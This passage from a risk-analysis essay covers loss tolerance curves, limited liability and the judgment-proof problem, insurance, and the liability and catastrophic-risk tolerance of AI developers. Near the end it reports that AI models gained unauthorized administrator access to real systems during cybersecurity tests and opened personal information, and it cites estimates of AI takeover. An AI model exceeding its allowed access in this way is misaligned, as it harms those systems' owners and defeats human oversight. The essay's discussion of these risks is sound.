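VaR(u) is the loss that the firm has only a T(u) chance of exceeding. The formula therefore gives the greatest horizontal distance by which the firm's curve lies to the right of the tolerance curve. If the executives' points are joined by straight lines on logarithmic axes, the tolerance curve falls below 1% just past $134 million, but the firm's curve doesn't until $300 million. The gap of $166 million is the firm's Loss VaR, and also the amount of insurance it needed for its plant.

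Evans and Verlander's v measures the vertical gap between the two curves as a ratio, and Loss VaR measures the horizontal gap in dollars. Both depend only on the point where the gap is worst. *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (Chambers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary Value-at-Risk and the two newer measures all have this form, and that it has an advantage.

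Suppose one analyst thinks a firm has a 10% chance of losing $10 million, while another thinks it has a 1% chance of losing $100 million. A cautious board could combine the two estimates by taking the higher probability at each loss. Under any of the three measures, the risk of the combined curve is the worse of the two analysts' risks, so if both analysts' curves pass, the combined curve passes. With a limit on the average loss, the combined curve could fail even if both analysts' curves pass, because each analyst's average is $1 million but the combined curve's average is $1.9 million. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only measures with the worst-point form always give the combined curve the worse of the two risks. The worst-point form, which Evans and Verlander consider a defect, is therefore useful to a board whose analysts disagree.

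### What a pass guarantees

A tolerance curve that falls to zero for large enough losses is itself the loss exceedance curve of an imaginary reference firm. Bignozzi and colleagues point out that passing the test then means that the real firm is no more likely than the reference firm to lose more than any given amount. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance.

Investors use the same condition to choose portfolios. Norkin and Pichler (2023), in *Portfolio Reshaping Under 1st Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, write it as

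F(t) ≤ F_ref(t) for every return t,

where F(t) is the chance that the chosen portfolio returns t or less, and F_ref(t) is the same chance for a reference portfolio. Anyone who prefers more money to less will prefer a portfolio that meets this condition to the reference one.

This is a strong reply to the decision analysts. Whether losses pass the test doesn't depend on how cautious anyone is. The analysts disagree about whether the example firm's R should be $33 million or $2 billion, but with either value, the firm should prefer losses that pass the test to the reference firm's losses.

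However, the guarantee compares the firm only with the reference firm, not with its other options, and the reference firm may be a poor standard. Suppose the executives' three points are joined by straight lines on logarithmic axes, the line continues at the same slope beyond $200 million, and the limit stays at 30% below $5 million. The reference firm then loses an average of about $10.6 million a year. The example firm loses $6 million a year on average, yet it fails the test because of its plant.

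A fail therefore shows only that a firm's risk is worse than the reference firm's at some size of loss, so people with different attitudes to risk could disagree about which firm they would rather own. If the board finds that the loss exceedance curve is above the tolerance curve at only one point, it has a reason to look closely at that point, but not proof that the firm should give up the activity.

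### Which properties hold

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a good risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Evans and Verlander use the word differently, for a rule that gives consistent preferences. Of these properties, subadditivity causes trouble for tolerance curves. It means that two risks together never need more capital than the total they need separately.

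Ordinary Value-at-Risk can require more capital for a merged business than for its parts combined. Under a rule that allows a 5% chance of any loss, each of the two subsidiaries with a 5% chance of losing $40 million needs no capital, but the merged business has a 9.75% chance of a loss and needs $40 million. Bignozzi and colleagues prove that Loss VaR has the same problem for every tolerance curve except one that permits no chance of any loss, and no firm could stay open under that curve.

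The usual alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of years. Each subsidiary loses an average of $40 million in its worst 5% of years, so together they need $80 million in capital. The merged business loses an average of $42 million in its worst 5%, so pooling the risks nearly halves the capital needed.

However, expected shortfall doesn't limit the chance of any particular loss. Suppose a venture has a 4% chance of losing $1 billion and a 96% chance of gaining $4 billion. The worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% that lose money and 1% that gain it, and their average is zero. A regulator using expected shortfall would let the firm hold no capital against the loss. Bignozzi and colleagues prove that, whatever loss a regulator names, some ventures that pass a 5% expected shortfall rule have almost a 5% chance of losing more than that.

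| Property | Tolerance curve (Loss VaR) | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| If every loss gets smaller, a firm that passed still passes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits the chance of each size of loss | Yes | No |
| Large gains cannot make up for large losses | Yes | No |
| Two risks never need more capital together than apart | No | Yes |

Decision analysts would object to the third row, which treats ignoring gains as a merit of a tolerance curve. Whether gains should count depends on whom the limit protects. The firm's owners receive the $4 billion if the venture succeeds, so they should count it. Its creditors and neighbors would get little or none of it, so a regulator acting for them has good reason to leave it out.

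Some other properties of the test are reassuring. An activity that passes will still pass if the firm makes it smaller, and *Star-shaped Risk Measures* (2021) takes its name from this property. Frittelli and colleagues' results also imply that if the firm tosses a coin to choose between two projects that each pass, the gamble passes too. Its curve is the average of the two projects' curves, and the average of two curves below a limit is also below it.

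Dividing the money between the two projects is riskier than tossing the coin. If each project has an independent 5% chance of losing $40 million, putting half the money in each gives a 9.75% chance of losing at least $20 million. A firm that allows a 5% chance of any loss would accept either project alone but not the split. A compromise between two acceptable budgets may therefore be unacceptable. For the same reason, Norkin and Pichler find that searching for the best portfolio is much harder under this condition than under a weaker one that reflects only the preferences of cautious investors.

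Pooling causes no problem when losses follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and the curve never accepts more than a 50% chance of a loss, because Loss VaR then meets Artzner and colleagues' conditions. Problems arise with rare, severe losses, such as the plant disaster, which are the main reason for drawing the curve.

*Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) proves that a Loss VaR rule is sensitive to large losses only if the accepted probability falls to zero as losses grow. A tolerance curve that stays flat at 0.5% beyond $200 million fails this condition, because it permits a loss of any size whose probability is below 0.5%.

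Researchers have suggested ways to repair the test. Bignozzi and colleagues note that a regulator could limit the savings from splitting by requiring capital at least equal to the average loss, because a firm's parts always have the same total average loss as the whole. Another option, adjusted expected shortfall, limits the average loss in the worst 10% of years, the worst 5%, the worst 1% and so on. If two firms each met those limits, together they would always meet limits twice as large, which is the kind of consistency Evans and Verlander want. But large gains could again offset large losses. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) compares adjusted expected shortfall and Loss VaR with a newer family of measures.

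### The line as a screen

Safety regulators reply, more practically, that the line is only the first step. *Societal risk criteria*, an article by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland, says the F-N criteria have drawbacks but are "undoubtedly helpful when used in context". That context is usually the duty to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). According to Risktec, another consultancy, this duty weakens as the risk falls, until near the lower line a firm may stop reducing it as soon as the cost would exceed the improvement.

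This answers much of the complaint that the line leaves out costs and average deaths. Suppose one plant follows Hong Kong's upper line from 1 to 1,000 deaths and another touches it only at 1,000, so both just pass. Over 30 years, the first would cause about 0.22 deaths on average and the second 0.03. At HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death, removing all the risk would be worth about £370,000 at the first plant and £50,000 at the second, before any multiple for gross disproportion. The first firm would have to spend far more on safety, although the two plants have the same score.

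However, ALARP does not help a plant that fails the upper line. A system that causes 1.1 deaths a year can still be above that line while one that causes 7.5 is below it. This matters a great deal in Flanders, where the limit is mandatory, but little where officials can excuse a breach, as they could under the old Dutch line.

Splitting a site can defeat the second step as well as the first. HSE's old lines were 100 times apart. If a company could divide a site that only just passed into 100 separately judged sites, each with an equal share of every risk, each would fall to the lower line, where the company would have to spend little more. The regulator therefore needs to fix a site's boundaries before calculating any risks, as HSE did.

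An executive's tolerance curve usually has no second step, but the example firm could add one by requiring managers to make any improvement that costs less than the average loss it prevents, even when the firm is within its tolerance. For instance, cutting the chance of the data theft from 5% to 4% would save $400,000 a year on average, so an improvement that did this for $100,000 a year would be worth buying even though the firm already passes its tolerance curve at $40 million.

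## Limited liability and losses beyond the firm's equity

If managers must make every improvement that costs less than the average loss it prevents, what they must do depends on whose losses they count. Limited liability means a company's owners can lose no more than they invested in it. If a loss exceeds the firm's equity, the rest falls on its lenders, its suppliers and anyone the firm has injured. A loss exceedance curve that counts only the owners' losses therefore ends at the firm's equity, even though the total harm can be much larger.

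### Where the owners' losses stop

The example firm has $200 million of equity and a 1% yearly chance of a $300 million disaster at its plant. Its losses average $6 million a year, but its owners do not bear all of that. In the 99% of years without a disaster, the outage and the data theft cost them an average of $3 million. In a disaster year they lose their $200 million and no more. Their average yearly loss is

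0.99 × $3 million + 0.01 × $200 million = $4.97 million.

The other $1.03 million a year falls on other people.

Suppose the plant handles something much more dangerous, so the same disaster would do $30 billion of harm, nearly all of it offsite. Society's average loss rises to $303 million a year. The owners' average loss stays at $4.97 million a year, because they still have only $200 million to lose.

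| | Disaster does $300 million of harm | Disaster does $30 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss to everyone | $6 million | $303 million |
| Owners' share | $4.97 million | $4.97 million |
| Share that falls on other people | $1.03 million | $298.03 million |
| Yearly value to everyone of halving the disaster's chance | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| Yearly value to the owners of halving it | $0.985 million | $0.985 million |

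A fire system that halved the chance of the disaster for $1.2 million a year would be worth buying in both cases, but executives who considered only the owners' money would refuse it in both, even when it would prevent an average of $150 million of harm a year.

The tolerance test doesn't correct this. Either plant gives the firm a 1% chance of losing all its equity, so the firm exceeds its executives' 0.5% limit by the same margin. If the firm halves that chance, it passes the test with either plant. An executive who sees only a curve of the firm's own losses can't tell whether a disaster that wiped out its equity would do $300 million or $30 billion of harm.

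An analyst can fix the graph by drawing a second curve for the harm to everyone, including people the firm could not compensate. For the more dangerous plant, this curve would stay at 1% up to $30 billion. A public authority is better placed than the firm's executives to set the limit for this curve, as with an F-N criterion line.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists describe a person or firm as judgment-proof if it could not pay all the damages that a court might award against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled how this affects safety. An injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h. For society, the best level of care is the one that minimizes

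x + p(x) × h.

An injurer whose assets, y, are less than the harm can pay only y. If it is indifferent to risk and must pay for every accident it causes, it minimizes

x + p(x) × y.

An injurer that could cause more harm than it can pay for spends too little on care, and if its assets are small enough, it spends nothing. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000 of harm. The injurer may also take up activities that it should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it could never pay more than the $100 million.

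Such firms also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium goes toward the $70,000 they could not have paid themselves. In the model, even risk-averse injurers buy no cover if their assets are below a certain level, and risk-neutral injurers never buy it.

The owners' decision also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law expects. Suppose the fire system costs $1.5 million a year, a court would expect the more dangerous plant to have it, and all the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Under strict liability, the system saves the owners $985,000 a year, so they refuse it. Under negligence, it frees them from liability and saves them the full $1.97 million a year that disasters cost them on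 average, so they buy it.

If the system cost $2.5 million a year, the owners would refuse it under either rule. Negligence has other weaknesses. A court has to know what a careful operator would have done, which is difficult with a new technology. A careful firm pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has little reason to consider whether to run the plant at all.

### Shares as an option

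The economist Robert Merton reached a related conclusion in 1974 while working out how to price corporate debt. If a firm has assets A and debts D, its owners are left with

max(A − D, 0).

Shareholders keep whatever remains after the firm pays its debts, and owe nothing more if its assets fall short. This is the payoff of a call option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy something at a fixed price. Here the option is on the firm's assets, and the price is the amount of its debts. Options become more valuable as the outcome becomes more uncertain, because the holder benefits from good results and is protected from the worst ones.

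Suppose the example firm can invest in a project with an even chance of gaining $300 million or losing $400 million. The project loses $50 million on average. But the owners would gain $300 million or lose $200 million, an average gain of $50 million. The firm's creditors would lose $100 million on average.

After a bad year, the owners have even more reason to cut spending on safety. If the firm's equity fell to $20 million, halving the chance of the plant disaster would be worth only about $90,000 a year to them.

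Managers may be less willing to gamble than this theory predicts, because they would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy. In the experiment by Laughhunn and colleagues, most managers became more cautious when a loss threatened ruin. But while the risk to their jobs gives managers a reason to avoid bankruptcy, it doesn't give them a reason to care how much harm a bankruptcy would cause.

Lenders can also protect themselves by charging more interest or writing conditions into the loan, as the example firm's bank did, so the owners pay for part of the risk they pass on. The plant's neighbors can't do this because they have no contract with the firm. In an American bankruptcy, people injured by the firm also usually collect only after lenders whose loans are secured by its property.

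### Evidence from oil wells and hazardous work

Oil and gas production is a good example of the judgment-proof problem, because a small producer can go bankrupt before it pays to plug its wells. In 2001 Texas began requiring producers to buy private insurance against damage that their own assets could not cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums based on each company's safety record and ability to pay environmental costs.

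Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's administrative records and variation in the requirement to measure the policy's effects. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, ended.

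This is strong evidence that limited liability affects how firms behave. An added cost might have reduced small firms' output even if they had already been paying for their pollution, but it would not obviously have made them cleaner. The result is a weaker guide to rare catastrophes, because insurers could judge a Texas driller by its record, and a firm that has never had a catastrophe has no such record.

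Many producers still have far too little cover. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The companies had bought $281 million of bonds to cover environmental losses, less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they estimated they owed. An outside estimate put the cost of cleaning up the wells they controlled as high as $10.3 billion.

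Texas had to cover almost all of a $10 million cleanup shortfall after the producer Weatherly went bankrupt. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), says of such cleanups: "If the money is gone, the money is gone." Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that Weatherly had paid its top executives a combined $8.6 million in the year before its bankruptcy.

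A large firm can also become judgment-proof on purpose, by moving its dangerous work into a small company. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, a delay that gives a company years to arrange its affairs so that it won't have to pay. They link the change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries, and suggest that firms may often have been spinning off their hazardous work.

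*Accidents Waiting to Happen* finds more mixed results. It compares unintended pollution releases across American states, which adopted strict liability at different times. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but this result appears only when the analysis accounts for states choosing their liability rules partly in response to their pollution. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

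The two studies disagree about whether liability creates more small firms, but both are consistent with dangerous work moving toward firms that have fewer assets to lose. Strict liability still reduced pollution overall, so the judgment-proof problem weakens the effect of liability but does not eliminate it.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Compulsory insurance can make a firm pay in advance for harm beyond its equity. If the more dangerous plant had to insure everything above the firm's $200 million, the average payout would be about $298 million a year. The firm earns about $30 million a year, so it could not afford the premium and would have to close the plant or make it much safer. Halving the chance of the disaster would cut a fair premium by about $149 million, roughly a hundred times the $1.5 million cost of the fire system.

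The premium falls only if the insurer can see that the firm has become safer. In Shavell's model, a firm that must buy full cover takes the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and no care if they can't. For example, a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant might skip extra inspections and staff training that don't affect its premium. Without insurance, it might have paid for them to protect its own $200 million.

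A requirement to buy insurance effectively bans an activity if no insurer will cover it. American insurers tried to build a market for pollution risks after Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* describes at least a dozen companies offering cover by 1983, backed by more than 40 insurers who had pooled their risks. By the end of 1984 the London reinsurers, who insure other insurers, had withdrawn. About eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, and only two covered heavy risks such as chemical plants.

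A government could instead require firms to have enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. This works well for moderate disasters. If the example firm raised its equity from $200 million to $300 million, halving the chance of the $300 million disaster would be worth $1.485 million a year to its owners, almost the full $1.5 million. But a firm of that size could never raise $30 billion.

Minimum asset requirements can also exclude firms that should be allowed to operate. In another of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but the average loss is only about $100,000. A firm might be willing and able to pay the $100,000 without having $2 million in assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that both kinds of requirement can improve decisions about risky activities, but that they also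 keep some firms with few assets out of activities they ought to be in.

Capital rules that set only a probability, such as the EU's 0.5% rule for insurers, also leave the size of the shortfall open.

### Pools and liability caps

US nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Under the current rules, a large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor it runs. The insurance and contributions together provide up to about $16 billion. Operators are not liable for damage beyond that, and Congress would decide what to do about it.

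Victims can therefore collect much more than a single utility might be able to pay, and every operator has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Unlike the pollution insurers, who could leave their pool, the operators must stay in this one as long as they are licensed.

However, the operator that caused the accident contributes no more per reactor than the others. It would lose its own plant, but its payment would not rise if the accident did $300 billion of harm instead of $30 billion. The cap also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear about $14 billion of the losses from a $30 billion accident. A capped pool is therefore better at compensating people than at making each operator careful.

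### Making individuals pay

Another remedy is to extend liability to parties connected to the firm, such as its parent company, shareholders or executives. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if those parties have assets of their own at stake and can control what the firm does.

Executives control the firm's risks but seldom have enough assets to cover losses beyond its equity. If the example firm's chief executive owned $10 million and could lose all of it after a disaster, halving the chance of a disaster would be worth $50,000 a year to her. A large parent company has more to lose, so firms that spin off hazardous operations try to cut their legal connection to them.

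The threat of prison, by contrast, does not depend on how much money someone has. But Shavell notes that criminal penalties are expensive for society to impose. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a particular person was to blame, and responsibility for a disaster is often spread across many people.

Direct safety rules avoid the problem of collecting money after a disaster. A regulator can require the fire system before the plant opens, and fine the firm while it can still pay. But the regulator has to know what to require. A firm that follows every rule still doesn't pay for the harm it is likely to cause, so it may build too many dangerous plants.

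### What an AI developer could pay

The largest AI developers are not judgment-proof for most of the harm they could do. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has $131 billion on hand. California's SB 53 treats more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident as catastrophic, and Anthropic could pay that amount more than a hundred times.

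COVID-19 killed about a million Americans. If a pandemic that began with help from an AI model killed as many, the deaths alone would amount to $10 trillion of harm at Howard's rate of $10 million per death.

| | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine per violation under California's SB 53 | $1 million | less than 0.001% |
| SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage | $1 billion | 0.8% |
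| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 1.1% |
| Pandemic with a million deaths | $10 trillion | 76 times as much |

Victims might collect much less than the $131 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic collapsed after doing $200 billion of harm, and its suppliers claimed the full $800 billion on equal terms with the victims, the victims would get a fifth of the $131 billion, or about $26 billion. The suppliers' actual claims would probably be smaller, since they could sell the computing to someone else.

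The owners of such a company can lose more than its cash, because the share price also reflects expected profits. This gives them a stronger reason to be careful than the table suggests. If the shares were worth $1 trillion and a safeguard cut the yearly chance of the pandemic from 0.1% to 0.05%, the safeguard would be worth $500 million a year to the owners and $5 billion a year to society.

### Insurance for AI in 2026

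Anthropic doubts that insurance could cover the gap. It warns in its IPO filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also states that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

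Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement of an ordinary copyright lawsuit. In the filing, the company also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay other parties' losses without a limit.

Insurers are also withdrawing AI coverage from companies that only use AI. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and the professional policies that cover mistakes in a company's work. Most customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

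In an interview with Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Kenneally's company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it benefits if insurers believe they lack that evidence. Still, if the 92% figure is even roughly right, insurers can't judge an AI company by the checks they already know how to make. In that case, Shavell's model predicts that compulsory insurance would do little to improve safety and might reduce it.

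Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy changes to build an AI insurance market that speeds up adoption. Whether slower adoption is a problem depends on why insurers are retreating from AI. If they have judged correctly that the risk costs more than the product is worth, slower adoption is the right result. If they can't estimate the risk, adoption of useful products may slow along with that of dangerous ones.

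### Fines, bills and near misses

The fines in current AI laws are small compared with the harm that safeguards could prevent. In the pandemic example, leaving out the safeguard would add $5 billion a year to society's average loss. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is one five-thousandth of that. The EU AI Act allows larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so 3% of that would be about $1 billion.

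Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes civil penalties tied to global annual revenue that rise with repeated violations. A government could impose them before any disaster, while the company could still pay. But the penalties would have to be very large to match the harm, and a regulator would have to notice the violation.

Anthropic (2026) also proposed in June that complying with a federal AI regime should not give a developer immunity from liability under state law. Lawsuits would then remain a second check if the federal rules were too weak, but the developer could still pay only what it had.

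Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when people misuse them. Criminal liability is more relevant to catastrophes, since the threat of prison still matters to an executive whose company is bankrupt.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to collect money for a catastrophe before it happens. In a 2024 paper, Weil argued for strict liability for dangerous AI development, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) after near misses. When a model did limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, a court would add damages for the catastrophic risk the developer could never have paid for. To make the developer pay the full expected cost, the damages for each near miss would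 be

uncollectable average loss per year ÷ number of near misses per year.

Suppose a developer with $131 billion creates a 0.1% yearly chance of the $10 trillion pandemic. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, of which the developer could pay only $131 million on average, leaving about $9.9 billion a year uncollectable. If near misses happened every four years on average, each would cost the developer about $39 billion, which it could pay. If they happened every 20 years, each would cost about $197 billion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. Weil's proposal therefore works best for kinds of disaster with frequent near misses.

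Some incidents might count as warnings. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

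A court would have to decide how much such an incident reveals about the chance of a catastrophe, and the two sides' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the actual harm. An intrusion that cost its victim $100,000 would not normally support an award of billions, so Weil's approach would probably need new legislation and might still face a constitutional challenge.

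### Reputation

Limited liability would matter less if firms had other reasons to avoid large disasters, such as protecting their reputation. Anthropic's filing warns that a severe incident could damage customers' trust and expose the company to lawsuits. A developer may lose far more from departing customers than from the damages it pays. If the example firm's $40 million data theft also drove away customers worth $60 million, its owners would lose $100 million and have a strong reason to prevent the theft.

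This is a good argument for losses that the firm survives, but it fails for losses that make the firm insolvent, because the owners have then already lost the value of the firm's reputation. Once the example firm's $200 million is gone, customers can't punish its owners any further, whether the disaster did $300 million of harm or $30 billion.

### Shareholders who own everything else

Many investors own small pieces of thousands of companies. Smith used this to argue that firms should be much bolder with their own money, but the same investors should want firms to be more cautious about harm to others. An investor who owned 1% of every company in a $100 trillion stock market, including an AI developer worth $1 trillion, would lose $10 billion if the developer failed. If the developer caused a disaster that cut the whole market by 10%, the investor would lose $100 billion, and so would not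 want the developer to treat the two events as equally bad.

However, these investors count harm only when it reduces share prices. A disaster that killed many people in a poor country might hardly affect their portfolios. These investors also often lack control. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and founders tend to have most of their wealth in one company.

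Investors also hear mostly about risks to themselves. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second prospectus for them. That prospectus would describe the risks that a second loss exceedance curve would plot.

### Leaders as possible victims

The leaders of an AI company and their families would probably be among the victims of a global catastrophe, and insolvency would not protect them. This gives them a reason to avoid a disaster that kills everyone, one they would not have for a chemical leak in another city.

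But executives' personal risk is small compared with what they may gain. Suppose an executive's shares would rise by $100 million if the company released a model with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. At Howard's rate of $10 million per death, the executive would value the risk to their own life at $10,000. If they valued their life a hundred times more highly, the figure would be $1 million, still a hundredth of the gain. At Howard's rate, the total expected loss for all eight billion people would be $80 trillion.

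Self-interest alone would lead this executive to release the model. Concern for other people, or a limit that someone else enforces, could stop them.

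## Whether AI leaders could state a coherent tolerance for catastrophe

A limit on catastrophic risk can't be enforced until someone states it, and the leaders of the largest AI developers have so far described theirs only in words. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the world should accept "bounded risks" in exchange for the benefits of AI, but not "the really catastrophic risk". *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would not severely restrict access to AI even to prevent every major hack and scam, because he expects people to do far more good with it than harm.

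When the New York City Council questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on October 5, they could not put a number on the worst case, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed four witnesses beforehand. Three work on policy, and the fourth, Logan Graham, heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models.

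Former employees were more forthcoming. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said developers may misjudge their own safety work because the field is more like psychology than engineering, since they train AI systems and don't really design them (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Former employees risk little by offering a personal guess, but a lawyer could quote a company's figure against it.

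### Forecasts and tolerances

Several company leaders have also given probabilities. Most of the figures below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and a press article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025).

| Who | Chance | Of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team (2026) | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
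| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI (2024) | 20% | Catastrophic harm | None reported |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google (by 2025) | 10% | Catastrophic harm | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None reported |

The statements in the table are forecasts of how likely the speaker thinks a disaster is. A tolerance is how likely a disaster could become before the speaker would stop, and none of the statements includes one. On a loss exceedance graph, a forecast belongs on EP(x) and a tolerance on T(x).

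Amodei's 25% forecast alone doesn't show how much risk he accepts by continuing to build AI. He accepts the full 25% only if the risk would disappear when Anthropic stopped. If he thinks the chance would be 26% without Anthropic, because less careful companies would lead, then by his own reckoning he is reducing the risk. If he thinks it would be 20% without Anthropic, he is accepting five percentage points.

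The missing time periods also matter, because the same forecast could be above or below a 1% yearly limit depending on the period it covers. If the yearly chance is constant, a 25% chance over ten years is about 2.8% a year, while a 25% chance over the rest of the century is about 0.4% a year.

### Five conditions

A tolerance for catastrophe should meet five conditions before anyone relies on it:

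1. The accepted probability falls as the harm grows.
2. It names a period and covers all the developer's models together.
3. The total is still acceptable when every developer adopts the same limit.
4. Somebody can compare it with an estimate of the actual risk.
5. It has stopped or delayed a project.

Altman's remark meets the condition about harm, since he would accept some chance of a bounded harm and none of a catastrophic one. Read literally, though, the remark sets zero tolerance for catastrophe, and a developer can be sure of meeting that only by building no powerful models. Company boards that claim zero tolerance have the same problem. If Altman meant that the chance should be very low, he didn't say how low.

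His boundary is also unclear. He put risks "that we understand" on the acceptable side, but people can understand an enormous risk, such as a pandemic caused by a known virus. He also put major hacks there, so a hack that cost $2 billion would be acceptable, even though OpenAI's written framework treats more than $1 billion of damage in one incident as severe harm. A podcast answer is not a policy, and it would be unfair to expect one to settle such cases.

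A limit that falls as the number of deaths rises can still fall too slowly. Suppose a developer accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 50 people and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one that kills a million. It would be accepting an average of 0.05 deaths a year from the first event and 100 a year from the second. To keep the average from rising, the accepted chance has to fall by at least the same factor as the number of deaths rises, which is a slope of −1 or steeper on an F-N graph.

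Developers can point to projects they have stopped. OpenAI slowed work on Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it based those decisions on the models' abilities and behavior and did not cite a probability limit.

### Adding up models, years and developers

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. An AI developer could likewise put biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control under one limit.

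A limit on the risk from each model would allow much more total risk than it appears to. A developer that released five models a year and accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe from each would be accepting a 4.9% chance a year, if the risks were independent. Models used only by the company's own staff would also have to count.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period for the limit might suit a company's business cycle, but point out that building a biological weapon can take several years. If the limit counted only harm that occurred within the year, an attack that began with this year's model and killed people three years later would never count against it. The developer could avoid this by counting all harm that follows from a year's releases, whenever it happens.

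Now suppose six developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^6 = 5.9% in one year, and 1 − 0.99^60 = 45% in ten years.

Each company could truthfully say it was 99% safe in any given year, while the industry had a nearly 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade. That is more than four times the minimum 10% chance of extinction in Hubinger's forecast, which caused a public outcry.

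The companies' risks might not be independent. If all six relied on the same flawed safeguard, their catastrophes could coincide completely, and the combined risk would be only 1% a year, or 9.6% over ten years. With a 1% limit for each company, the true ten-year risk is probably between 9.6% and 45%.

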